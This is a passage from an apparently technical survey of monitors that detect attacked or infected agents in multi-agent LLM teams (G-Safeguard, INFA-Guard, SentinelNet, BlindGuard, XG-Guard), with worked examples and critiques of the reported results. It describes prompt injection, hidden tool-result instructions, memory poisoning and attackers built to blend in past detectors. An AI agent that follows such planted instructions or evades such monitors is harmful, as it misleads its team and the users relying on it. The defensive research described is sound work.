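In the four-agent team, agent 1 writes to agents 2 and 3, which both write to agent 4. This example replaces each embedding with one number, 0.1 for text arguing that gold conducts well and 0.9 for text arguing that it does not. An attacker has rewritten agent 3's prompt, and agent 4 has adopted the false claim. Agent 3 hedged in one of its messages to agent 4, so the edge from agent 3 to agent 4 has the number 0.7. The other edges have 0.1.

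In this example, ψ averages the sender's number and the edge's number, AGGR averages over the senders, and COMB subtracts that average from the agent's own number. The scoring function is f(h) = 10h − 6. A trained detector would learn its own versions of all four functions.

| Agent | Own number | Average from senders | New number | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No senders, so 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
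| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.9 | (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Agents 3 and 4 make the same claim, so a filter that reads their texts separately cannot distinguish them. The update can, because nothing agent 3 read explains its claim, while one of the two agents that write to agent 4 had already made that claim.

This formula passes information only in the direction of the arrows. No agent sends messages to agent 1, so its score depends only on its own text and stays the same whether agents 2 and 3 accept or reject what it tells them. If an attacker compromises the first agent in a one-way chain, the graph adds no information to that agent's score.

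Training compares each probability with a label y, which is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for any other. The cross-entropy loss for one agent in one round is

loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

and training adjusts the functions to lower its average. Agent 3 has the label 1 and a probability of 0.88, so its loss is only 0.13. Agent 4 is less straightforward. If its label is 0, the loss is 0.20 and little needs to change. If its label is 1, the loss is 1.70, and training will push the functions towards flagging agents that repeat what they have read.

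Agent 4 counts as attacked under Wang and colleagues' definition. However, *INFA-Guard* describes G-Safeguard as a detector of the original attackers only, and the accuracy Wang and colleagues report is for recognising attackers. A detector trained to treat agent 4 as honest will leave it free to pass the claim on.

### How well G-Safeguard worked

To create training data, Wang and colleagues generated graphs with densities from 0.2 to 1, paired them with questions, and kept 800 pairs at random. They ran three kinds of attack:

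- **Prompt injection:** On multiple-choice questions, the attacker's prompt supplied an answer, called it "definitely right", and told the agent to persuade the others without mentioning where it came from. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the attacker simply contradicted the other agents, even when they were right.
- **Tool attack:** The result of a tool call contained a hidden instruction, taken from a test set called InjecAgent. The attacker extracted the instruction and passed it to the other agents.
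- **Memory attack:** The attacker's context contained false passages. Its prompt told it to answer from them and convince the others, so it may have been misled rather than deceptive.

All the training conversations came from teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The tests covered chain, tree, star and random graphs, and added four other models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3. All five models date from 2024.

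The table shows ASR, measured here as a percentage of agents, for some of the tests. "Start" is the ASR before the agents exchanged any messages.

| Model, topology and attack | Start | After three rounds, unguarded | After three rounds, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, star, prompt (commonsense) | 24.68 | 74.37 | 29.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3, random, prompt (MMLU) | 3.97 | 45.71 | 5.11 |
| GPT-4o, star, prompt (maths) | 10.59 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
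| Llama 3.1 70B, star, memory | 8.54 | 50.61 | 20.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain, memory | 11.11 | 50.88 | 38.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, star, tool | 2.67 | 40.18 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chain, tool | 50.00 | 69.61 | 60.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star, tool | 6.67 | 16.67 | 25.00 |

These values come from the February 2025 preprint and are safer to use than the differences printed beside them. For example, a memory attack on a GPT-4o-mini chain had an ASR of 18.13 per cent without the guard and 9.95 per cent with it, a fall of 8.18 points, but the preprint gives the difference as 33.58. The preprint's main table and appendix also disagree in places. For tool attacks on a DeepSeek-V3 chain, the main table gives an ASR of 42.67 per cent both with and without the guard, while the appendix gives 50.88 per cent with it.

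Wang and colleagues claim, in the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2025, that G-Safeguard recovers "over 40% of the performance" under prompt injection. The preprint's values support this in three of the 60 combinations of model, topology and question set, all with DeepSeek-V3. The average improvement on commonsense questions was about 21 points, which is still a large effect. Performance on those questions improved for every model and topology, although the detector was trained only on GPT-4o-mini conversations. On maths questions there was little to recover because the attack barely worked.

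A monitor that works by cutting links between agents cannot repair an agent that has fallen for an attack on its own. In the tool attacks, half of the Llama agents in the chain were already following the hidden instruction before they read anything from another agent. Wang and colleagues had chosen cases that GPT-4o-mini resisted, and Llama was evidently less resistant to them.

The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to explain. Its guarded teams did worse than its unguarded ones against tool attacks in all four topologies, by between 3 and 9 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 120 answers per topology, so each gap amounts to between four and ten agents. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size in one topology, but less plausibly in all four. Perhaps the detector mistook honest Claude agents for attackers and cut off those that were resisting the instruction.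 The published figures do not include the false-positive rate needed to check this.

Wang and colleagues report that the detector recognised attackers with an accuracy above 75 per cent in most of the memory-attack tests, and above 80 per cent in teams built with CAMEL, a framework that gives each agent a different role. These figures are hard to interpret on their own. If one agent in eight is an attacker and accuracy is the share of all agents classified correctly, a monitor that never flags any agent would score 87.5 per cent. If accuracy is instead the share of attackers found, it does not count false alarms.

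A graph neural network applies the same functions at every node, so it can run on a team of any size. Wang and colleagues trained their guard on teams of eight agents and tested it on teams of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. In the 65-agent team, ASR after three rounds was 50.77 per cent without the guard and 11.54 per cent with it. At the other sizes, ASR reached 23 to 27 per cent without the guard and stayed at or below 3.5 per cent with it. The guard clearly lowered ASR, but the sample is small. Every percentage for the 65-agent team is a multiple of 1/260, which suggests that the team was tested on only four or five conversations.

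### Why infected agents may need a label of their own

G-Safeguard can act only after the agents have exchanged messages, and by then some of them may have adopted the false claim. *INFA-Guard* let attackers spread their claims for one round, then compared acting on the attackers alone with acting on both the attackers and the agents they had infected. After three rounds, leaving the infected agents in place raised ASR by 11 per cent under memory attacks and 30 per cent under tool attacks.

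INFA-Guard sorts agents into attackers, infected agents and benign agents. It labels an agent as infected if nobody attacked it directly, its first answer was sound, and a later answer was not. The definition doesn't require another agent to have caused the change, so an agent that reaches a wrong answer through its own reasoning gets the same label as one that an attacker persuaded.

The time at which an agent's answer changed helps to separate attackers from infected agents. G-Safeguard's edge function discards the order of messages, but INFA-Guard calculates three features for each agent: its latest reply, the change since its previous reply, and the average of all its replies. With one-number embeddings, agents 3 and 4 might look like this after three rounds:

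| Agent | Replies in rounds 1 to 3 | Latest | Change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (attacker) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 (infected) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

The attacker and the infected agent give identical latest replies, but the attacker held that position from the beginning and the infected agent adopted it later. The first round has no earlier reply, so INFA-Guard uses the latest reply for all three features.

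An infection also looks different after one round than after three. INFA-Guard passes every graph through one shared layer, then picks a branch of the network based on the number of rounds so far. Each branch has its own trained functions, with one layer in the first branch, two in the second, and three in later ones, so later branches can combine information from further away. This suits the spread of a claim, which can reach more distant agents as the conversation goes on. The branch outputs the probability that each agent is an attacker and, separately, the probability that it is infected.

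### Using the graph to find the source

If agent 4 caught a false claim from another agent, at least one agent that writes to it must have passed the claim on. INFA-Guard builds this into training by adding a penalty to the usual losses for attackers and infected agents:

penalty = P(infected) × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²

A is the highest attack probability among the agent's neighbours, and I is their highest infection probability. Suppose agent 4 has an infection probability of 0.8, while A and I are both 0.1. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.52. If A rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.006. Training therefore discourages the detector from calling an agent infected when none of its neighbours has a high attack or infection probability. The penalty counts for a tenth as much as each of the other losses.

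The same idea applies while the team is running. INFA-Guard smooths each agent's infection probability over time, giving the new value a weight of 0.3 and the old average a weight of 0.7. If the average was 0.20 and the new probability is 0.60, the average becomes 0.32, a rise of 0.12. When an agent appears to be infected but none of its neighbours has been flagged, there are two possible outcomes:

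- If the agent is more than two steps from any known attacker and its average has risen by less than 0.05, INFA-Guard treats it as a false alarm.
- Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbour, as an attacker or as infected depending on which probability is higher.

When the probability for an agent that still appears benign rises by 0.05 or more, INFA-Guard also flags that agent's most suspicious neighbour. This could catch a source early. But the rule sets no minimum for the neighbour's own probability, so it flags a neighbour even if they all look harmless. If agent 7 invents a fact without outside influence, INFA-Guard could wrongly flag an honest agent that writes to it.

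INFA-Guard then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. It keeps infected agents in the team but has a language model rewrite their replies. Replacement works well enough in a debate, where any agent can do any other's job. But in the email assistant described earlier, replacing a compromised Responder with a copy of the Summarizer would leave no agent to answer emails.

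### INFA-Guard's results

*INFA-Guard* compares the method with G-Safeguard and several other defences on the same kinds of attack. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds in random graphs.

| Model and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt (commonsense) | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt (MMLU) | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
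| GPT-4o-mini, prompt (maths) | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt (commonsense) | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt (MMLU) | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt (maths) | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, tool | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, memory | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

Averaged over the ten rows, INFA-Guard lowered ASR by 33 points and G-Safeguard by 27. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a graph detector with some form of intervention at all, though INFA-Guard's extra six points are worth having, particularly against tool and memory attacks. AgentSafe, which restricts what agents can access and checks their identities, did better than INFA-Guard against tool attacks on Qwen3 teams, bringing ASR down to 0.3 per cent.

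The team's final answers also improved. On 60 commonsense questions with GPT-4o-mini, the majority answer was right 25 times (41.7 per cent) without a defence, 41 times (68.3 per cent) with G-Safeguard and 46 times (76.7 per cent) with INFA-Guard. The two detectors therefore differ by five questions.

Part of that gap may come from a stronger model answering the question, rather than from better detection. INFA-Guard's rewriting prompt for infected agents' replies includes an instruction to "give the correct answer" as well as to remove harmful content. In the experiments, GPT-4o did the rewriting, while the agents it corrected ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Removing INFA-Guard's treatment of flagged agents raised ASR to 12.9 per cent, a larger increase than removing any other component caused. A fairer comparison would give G-Safeguard the same rewriting step.

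INFA-Guard also transferred to larger teams without retraining. After three rounds, it kept ASR at 9.1 per cent with 20 agents and 9.2 per cent with 50, compared with 20.9 and 17.3 per cent without a defence. In the comparison of token use, INFA-Guard increased input tokens by 7.2 per cent and output tokens by 9.3 per cent. G-Safeguard increased neither, because the only language model it uses is the small one that makes the embeddings.

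### Scoring neighbours without a central monitor

G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard both need one program that can read every message. If that program fails or an attacker takes it over, the whole team loses its protection. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) instead puts a detector inside each agent. Each agent scores the replies it receives and decides which agents to ignore. This also suits teams whose agents belong to different organisations, because no agent needs access to another's prompt or memory.

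The detector is a reward model, a language model trained to score a text instead of continuing it. Feng and Pan started with Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run beside each agent. The detector's input is the question, a summary of the debate so far and one agent's reply. A higher score R means a more reliable reply.

The detector was trained on more than 100,000 pairs of replies from simulated debates among five agents, one or two of them attackers. The attackers used persuasion, exploited the topology or altered messages in transit. Each training example contains a good reply and a bad reply to the same question, along with a reference answer. One question is which of four statements about lightning is false. The good reply picks the claim that swimming in a thunderstorm is a good idea. The bad reply rejects a true statement about the average number of deaths per day, on the grounds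 that an average does not mean somebody dies every day.

The main part of the loss depends on the gap between the scores:

ranking loss = −ln σ(R(good) − R(bad))

The loss is 0.13 if the good reply scores 2 and the bad one 0, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed. Training therefore pushes the scores of good replies above those of bad ones, without requiring any particular score to mean "safe".

Feng and Pan add a second loss of the same form, which compares the good reply with the reference answer and which they intend to keep good replies close to the facts. As written, the formula does not do this, because −ln σ(R(good) − R(reference)) keeps shrinking as the good reply's score rises above the reference's. It would reward the model for scoring the agent's reply higher than the authoritative answer.

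In each round, an agent ranks the replies it receives and blacklists the k agents with the lowest scores. It ignores them for the rest of the debate, although other agents may still listen to them. In graph terms, each agent cuts some of its own incoming edges. SentinelNet uses the graph less than the other two detectors do, because the score depends on the text of the reply and the debate, not on the links between agents.

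With a fixed k, the detector also flags k agents whether or not there is an attack. The tests used teams of eight with three attackers, so a perfect ranking makes no mistakes if k is 3. In a team with no attackers, the same setting would make every agent ignore three honest agents after the first round.

### How accurate SentinelNet was

Feng and Pan tested SentinelNet on six question sets, and it classified between 85.9 and 92.1 per cent of agents correctly. It flagged 8 to 13 per cent of honest agents and missed 9 to 14 per cent of attackers. These are good results, but they fall short of the abstract's claim of "near-perfect detection", close to 100 per cent within two rounds.

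In the same tests, G-Safeguard's accuracy was between 68 and 73 per cent. Since five of the eight agents were honest, a monitor that flagged nobody would have scored 62.5 per cent. The comparison may be unfair to G-Safeguard. Feng and Pan describe it as a defence that works only after the event, but Wang and colleagues designed it to run after every round. Feng and Pan also do not describe how they trained it, and a detector that needs training can score poorly if another team trains it on unsuitable data.

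SentinelNet did not fully restore the teams' accuracy. Without an attack, teams answered 97 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. After three rounds with SentinelNet, they answered 90 to 94 per cent correctly under the attacks used in training and 83 to 88 per cent under three attacks that were not. Feng and Pan consider those three attacks stronger, so it is unclear from these figures alone how much of the difference arose because the attacks were unfamiliar.

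Scoring added about 5 per cent to the running time, or between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds. The amount of scoring rises with the square of the team's size, because every agent scores every other agent. Going from eight agents to 80 raises the number of scores per round from 56 to 6,320.

Spreading the detectors across the team protects against the failure of one copy, but every agent runs the same reward model, so a false argument that gets a high score from one copy will probably get a high score from the others. Feng and Pan argue that "independent detectors" would catch attackers who distort the debate gradually or work together. They did not test this, and the detectors are not very independent, because they are copies of one model scoring nearly the same debate.

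### What labels cost and what they tie the detector to

In a simulation, labelling attackers takes almost no work, because the experimenters know whose prompt they changed. Labelling infected agents takes more, since somebody has to judge each agent's answers over time. For 800 conversations in which eight agents each answer four times, a person would have to judge 25,600 answers, which would take about 430 hours at one minute each.

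Multiple-choice questions avoid this expense because a program can compare each answer with the correct letter. Where the wording varied, as in the memory attacks, *INFA-Guard* used GPT-4o-mini to compare the reply with a known answer. Neither method works for a team that writes software or plans a marketing campaign, where there may be no single correct answer. In real logs, messages from an unnoticed attack will also be labelled "honest", so training will teach the detector to accept them. Both *INFA-Guard* and Feng and Pan acknowledge their dependence on labels and suggest approximate labels, such as a model's own predictions, as a partial remedy. These would save labour but pass the predicting model's mistakes on to the detector.

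Labels based on correct answers also give the detector a narrow definition of an attack. SentinelNet learns to give low scores to bad arguments and wrong answers, so it could penalize an honest agent that makes an unusual mistake. It may also give a high score to an agent that reveals a user's private schedule to a stranger, because everything the agent says is true. To catch such leaks, the developer would have to collect examples and label the disclosure as the fault.

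The attackers' prompts may also leave traces in the training text. In one prompt, Feng and Pan told the attacker to stress its honesty, reliability and loyalty. A detector could learn to recognise that style of persuasion and miss an attacker that makes the same false claim in a neutral tone. Training on a mix of attacks, as all three projects did, reduces this risk but does not remove it. Detectors still need separate tests on attacks and teams unlike those in training.

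Even a harmless software change can require retraining. The functions in G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard are fitted to the numbers produced by one embedding model. If a developer replaces that model, the same sentence becomes a different list of numbers, and the trained functions no longer apply. The developer can still reuse the old conversations and labels if the original text was kept. If the developer instead gives the agents new roles or a new language model, the stored conversations may no longer resemble what the agents write, and the developer has to run and label the simulated attacks again.

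## Detectors trained only on normal traffic

A detector that learns from labelled attacks may fail when attackers change their methods. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks. G-Safeguard's AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 in their main tests, where it had apparently been trained on memory attacks. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) reports a similar problem with INFA-Guard, whose ASR on commonsense questions rose from 23.3 to 45.8 per cent as the attacks evolved. ASR also rose in undefended teams, so the attacks had become stronger as well as different, but a detector that kept updating itself lost only about four points.

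Attacks cannot be labeled before they happen, so some detectors train only on conversations that contain no attack. They learn how honest agents' messages relate to one another and flag any agent that does not fit the pattern. BlindGuard and XG-Guard, both built for agent teams, work this way.

### The assumption that bad agents stand out

Both detectors assume that a bad agent's messages differ from those of its neighbours or from the team's usual pattern. Suppose four agents all write to one another, and we reduce each agent's messages to a single number, giving 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. A simple anomaly score is an agent's number minus the mean of the other three.

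| Agent | Own number | Mean of the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

Agent 4 stands out clearly, and the monitor found it without any examples of attacks. Because this method looks for outliers, it works only while most of the agents are behaving normally.

In a complete graph, an agent's neighbours are the rest of the team. In other graphs, comparing an agent with its neighbours and comparing it with the team can give different results. Suppose the four agents form a one-way chain, an attacker has compromised agent 3, and agent 4 has copied agent 3's claim, so the numbers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Agent 4 reads only agent 3, so it differs from its neighbour by 0 and looks normal, but it differs from the mean of the other three agents by 0.5.

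The assumption can also fail for a single agent. Miao and colleagues give an example in which agents estimated the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed some malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as the teacher's mood. An honest agent could also look suspicious because it laid out its calculation in an unusual format or assumed a 50 per cent chance that the substitute teacher would collect the work.

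Detection may also depend on whether agents work synchronously. In *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), BlindGuard's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82 in synchronous teams but only 0.50 to 0.55 in asynchronous ones. One likely reason is that asynchronous agents may be at different stages of a task, so their honest messages would have less in common and a malicious message would be harder to pick out.

### How BlindGuard describes an agent

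BlindGuard first converts each agent's reply into an embedding with SentenceBERT, a small language model that Miao and colleagues leave unchanged during training. It then collects three lists of numbers for each agent:

- the agent's own embedding;
- a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings;
- the average embedding of the whole team.

A small neural network, g, turns these into a single list:

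z(i) = g(own embedding, neighbour average, team average)

In the fully connected example, agent 4's three inputs would be 0.9, 0.13 and 0.325, while agent 1's would be 0.1, 0.40 and 0.325. The third input, the team average, gives the network a reference point for the other two. It is the same for every agent, so it cannot distinguish agents by itself, but it helps in cases like the chain above, where an infected agent agrees with the only agent it reads.

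G-Safeguard can pass information along several links by repeating its update. BlindGuard averages over each agent's neighbours only once, so more distant agents affect that agent's description only through the team average.

### Random noise in place of attacks

A detector trained on nothing but honest agents has nothing to contrast them with. BlindGuard therefore picks some honest agents at random and corrupts their embeddings:

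corrupted x = x + α × (length of x) × (random direction)

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (3, 4), so its length is 5. With α at 0.8, the corruption moves it a distance of 4. If the random direction is (0.8, −0.6), the result is (6.2, 1.6). The cosine similarity between the original and corrupted embeddings is 0.78, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

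Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so almost every random direction is close to perpendicular to the original. Nearly all the fakes will therefore have a similarity of about 0.78 to the reply they came from. They differ from it in arbitrary ways, and many probably don't match any sentence that anyone would write.

Miao and colleagues argue in an appendix that their corruption is "semantics-aware", meaning it reflects how real attacks change a message's meaning. In the formula, however, the direction of the corruption is random. An attacker who changes "gold conducts well" to "gold conducts badly" moves the message in a particular direction, and perhaps not very far. They acknowledge that BlindGuard may miss attacks written to stay close to normal messages.

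The size of the corruption, α, may matter less than its direction. On prompt injection in random graphs, AUROC was 0.52 with α at 0.03, between 0.73 and 0.75 with α from 0.3 to 0.8, and 0.63 with α at 10. Miao and colleagues used 0.8 throughout, the best of the five values they tried. A developer with no labelled attacks couldn't make that comparison, because calculating AUROC requires knowing which agents are bad. However, any value from 0.3 to 0.8 would have done nearly as well.

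### Training and scoring in BlindGuard

The network g learns by contrast. Training pulls the descriptions of honest agents together, pulls those of corrupted agents together, and pushes the two groups apart. For an honest agent i and another honest agent j, the loss is

loss = −ln[exp(s(i, j)/τ) / (exp(s(i, j)/τ) + sum of exp(s(i, k)/τ) over corrupted agents k)]

where s is cosine similarity and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Take τ as 0.5 and a single corrupted agent. If agent i has a similarity of 0.9 to the honest agent and 0.2 to the corrupted one, the loss is 0.22. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69, and training will push the corrupted agent away.

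Miao and colleagues preferred the contrastive approach to an honest-or-corrupted classifier because a classifier might learn to recognise only their artificial noise. The contrastive approach learns from the same noise, so it can reduce that risk but not remove it.

Once the team is running, BlindGuard adds no noise. It scores each agent by how little it resembles the team:

score(i) = −(average of s(i, j) over all agents j, including i)

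Suppose three honest agents have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to an attacker. Each honest agent scores −0.725 and the attacker scores −0.325, so the attacker ranks highest. The calculation added little time to three rounds of conversation, which took 0.56 minutes with BlindGuard and 0.53 minutes without it.

### How well BlindGuard detects attackers

Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in every team, and BlindGuard flagged the three with the highest scores. The attacks were similar to those used on G-Safeguard and included two sets of memory attacks, one based on commonsense questions and one on PoisonRAG, a method of planting false documents for a model to retrieve. The table averages the GPT-4o-mini results over chain, tree, star and random graphs, and gives ASR in per cent after three rounds.

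| Attack | BlindGuard AUROC | ASR, no defence | ASR, BlindGuard | ASR, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (commonsense) | 0.79 | 41.9 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| Prompt (MMLU) | 0.85 | 37.6 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| Prompt (maths) | 0.69 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Tool | 0.86 | 44.1 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| Memory (PoisonRAG) | 0.83 | 22.8 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Memory (commonsense) | 0.75 | 24.8 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

BlindGuard clearly helps, though less than Miao and colleagues suggest. They report an AUROC above 0.80 "in most cases", but it exceeded 0.80 in only 11 of the 24 combinations of attack and topology. BlindGuard also did not always beat the older graph methods. DOMINANT matched its average of 0.69 on maths, and PREM did slightly better than BlindGuard on tool attacks, averaging 0.89.

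The AUROC values also seem to come from the yes-or-no flags, not from the full ranking of scores. If the teams had eight agents, as G-Safeguard's training teams did, then flagging exactly three when exactly three are bad gives

AUROC = 0.2 + 0.8 × recall

Over 60 conversations, this formula can produce only multiples of 1/225, and almost every AUROC in the main results is one of these. If the AUROCs were computed with this formula, the 0.79 for prompt injection on commonsense questions means that BlindGuard found about 74 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the honest agents.

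ASR is an even less direct measure of detection. On the same commonsense questions, DOMINANT had an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, but still lowered the average ASR from 41.9 to 33.3 per cent. BlindGuard lowered it to 24.9 per cent. About half of BlindGuard's benefit could therefore come from cutting off any three agents, which leaves the attackers fewer routes.

BlindGuard's best result came in the test where G-Safeguard had trained on prompt injection and then faced memory attacks. BlindGuard's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.79, at least 11 points higher than G-Safeguard's in every topology. G-Safeguard was far better on attacks it had trained on. An operator with some labelled attacks might therefore do best to run both kinds of detector, although Miao and colleagues did not test the combination.

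BlindGuard was also tested against an attacker designed to blend in. The attacker's prompt contained the correct answer and told it to imitate the reasoning for that answer while arguing for a wrong one. AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84, about the same as for the ordinary attack. That is encouraging, but the attacker followed one fixed instruction and could not revise its messages after seeing which ones BlindGuard caught.

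### XG-Guard's sentence and word views

An attack may occupy only a few words of a reply. If an agent adds a request for a user's address to two paragraphs of sound analysis, the embedding of the whole reply may hardly change. XG-Guard, which Pan and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, therefore analyzes each reply in two ways.

The sentence view starts with one embedding for the whole reply. A graph neural network mixes in information from the agents linked to it, and XG-Guard then adds the original embedding back:

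sentence numbers of agent i = GNN(all replies, links) + reply embedding of i

Without that last step, repeated averaging could make an attacker's numbers look like those of its honest neighbours.

The word view works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. XG-Guard embeds each token separately and adds the reply's embedding, so that the token carries some context. Replies have different numbers of tokens, so the network receives the average token of each reply. XG-Guard then adds the network's output to every individual token:

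numbers of token w = GNN(average tokens, links) + (token embedding + reply embedding)

### A prototype for each conversation

XG-Guard decides what is normal by averaging the agents' numbers into two prototypes of the current discussion, one for sentences and one for words. An agent's sentence score is its distance from the sentence prototype. Its word score is the average distance of its tokens from the word prototype.

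With the four numbers used earlier, the prototype is 0.325, and the agents' distances from it are 0.225, 0.125, 0.225 and 0.575. Agent 4 still stands out, although including it raised the prototype from 0.13.

The main weakness Pan and colleagues found in the older methods is that they learn one fixed standard of normality. Using a new prototype for each conversation avoids this, so a team discussing gold and a team discussing homework each have their own standard.

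XG-Guard trains by comparing each agent with the prototype of its own conversation and with that of another conversation chosen at random, without using artificial noise. It learns to give the agent a high match with its own conversation's prototype and a low match with the other. For example, the gold team's replies should match the gold prototype but not the homework one.

This teaches the detector to notice replies that belong to a different discussion. A hidden instruction to look up personal details might well look like such a reply, but a false claim that gold conducts badly looks much less like one because it is still about gold. The mismatched pairs also have a weight of only 0.00001 to 0.0001 in the loss, so most of the training pulls agents towards the theme of their own conversation.

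Anyone reimplementing XG-Guard from the paper should check the sign of the scores. Pan and colleagues call the training outputs anomaly scores, but the loss raises them for matching pairs, which makes sense only if a high score means a good match.

### How XG-Guard combines the two scores

XG-Guard puts the sentence scores S and the word scores W on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The final score is

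final score = S + Cov(S, W) × W

The covariance, Cov(S, W), is positive when the two views tend to rank agents in the same order and negative when they tend to rank them in opposite orders. If it is 0.8 and agent 4 scores 1.5 in both views, the agent's final score is 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.7. If the covariance is instead −0.8 and the agent's word score is −1.5, the final score is still 2.7, because the negative covariance reverses the sign of the word score.

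This reversal was essential in the tests. On tool attacks, the sentence view alone had an AUROC of 0.91. When Pan and colleagues averaged the two views, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.48, no better than guessing. With the covariance formula, it was 0.99. They think conspicuous words can pull the word prototype towards the attackers, leaving the honest agents further from it.

The formula favors the sentence view whenever the views disagree. This could be a problem in the case for which Pan and colleagues added the word view, when a malicious phrase is too short to affect the sentence scores. The two sets of scores may then be nearly unrelated. If so, their covariance will be close to 0, and the word view's scores will have little weight. If the sentence view ranks the agents wrongly, the formula will reverse a correct ranking from the word view.

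### Explaining why an agent was flagged

BlindGuard gives an operator a score and nothing else. XG-Guard can also mark the words that contributed to it. Each token receives

contribution = Cov(S, W) × distance of the token from the word prototype

and XG-Guard displays the reply with a redder background behind the tokens that contributed most. In the case studies Pan and colleagues show, the marked phrases include "should be accepted as accurate", from an agent trying to persuade the others, and "find the personal details", from a tool attack. An operator could see at a glance that the first agent was demanding trust and that the second was after private data.

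XG-Guard occasionally produced meaningless highlights on punctuation, because the text encoder can store information about nearby words in the numbers that represent a comma or full stop.

Pan and colleagues checked the explanations only by looking at examples like these. They did not measure how often the marked words were the ones that mattered. One test would be to delete the marked words, score the reply again, and see whether the score falls further than it does after deleting the same number of random words. Another would be to ask people who know what the attacker injected to mark the text, then compare their marks with XG-Guard's.

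The meaning of the marks also depends on the sign of the covariance. The words with the largest contributions are those furthest from the team's theme when the covariance is positive, and those closest to the prototype when it is negative. The operator would need to know the sign before concluding that a red word is one the rest of the team would not use.

Even a correct mark shows only where a reply differs, not what caused the difference. "Find the personal details" might come from a planted instruction, another agent's message, or a legitimate user request. The operator has to search the log for the phrase's first appearance to find out which. SentinelAgent's alerts contain less detail about the wording but more about the cause.

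### How XG-Guard compares

Pan and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' tests with the same attacks, topologies and rule for flagging agents. The table again averages results over the four topologies. "Older method" means whichever of DOMINANT, PREM and TAM had the highest average AUROC on that test.

| Attack | AUROC, older method | AUROC, BlindGuard | AUROC, XG-Guard | AUROC, G-Safeguard | ASR, BlindGuard | ASR, XG-Guard |
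|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (commonsense) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 24.3 | 22.5 |
| Prompt (MMLU) | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Prompt (maths) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| Tool | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| Memory (PoisonRAG) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| Memory (commonsense) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 14.4 | 2.1 |

XG-Guard is a much better detector, and it nearly matches G-Safeguard on tool attacks, maths and PoisonRAG without training on labelled attacks. The claim that it "consistently" exceeds 0.90 in every setting is slightly too strong, since it scored 0.87 on the chain and just under 0.90 on the tree for prompt injection on commonsense questions.

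Better detection did not always lead to a much lower ASR. On those commonsense questions, XG-Guard's AUROC was 12 points higher than BlindGuard's, but its ASR was less than two points lower. G-Safeguard identified nearly every attacker on the same questions, yet its ASR was still 18.8 per cent. Most of that remaining ASR probably comes from honest agents getting the answer wrong by themselves.

A poor detector can leave a team worse off than having none. When Pan and colleagues tested memory attacks on commonsense questions, ASR was 21 to 28 per cent in undefended teams but 38 to 49 per cent in teams guarded by DOMINANT, PREM or TAM. Miao and colleagues ran what should be the same test and found no such pattern. In their chain teams, for example, PREM lowered ASR to 15.7 per cent, while Pan and colleagues measured 42.0 per cent. Neither group explains the difference, so small gaps between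 detectors in these tables deserve little weight.

XG-Guard's settings also raise doubt about how "blind" it is. On commonsense questions, Pan and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for memory attacks than for prompt injection, and a different weight for the mismatched pairs. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming would not know which settings to choose.

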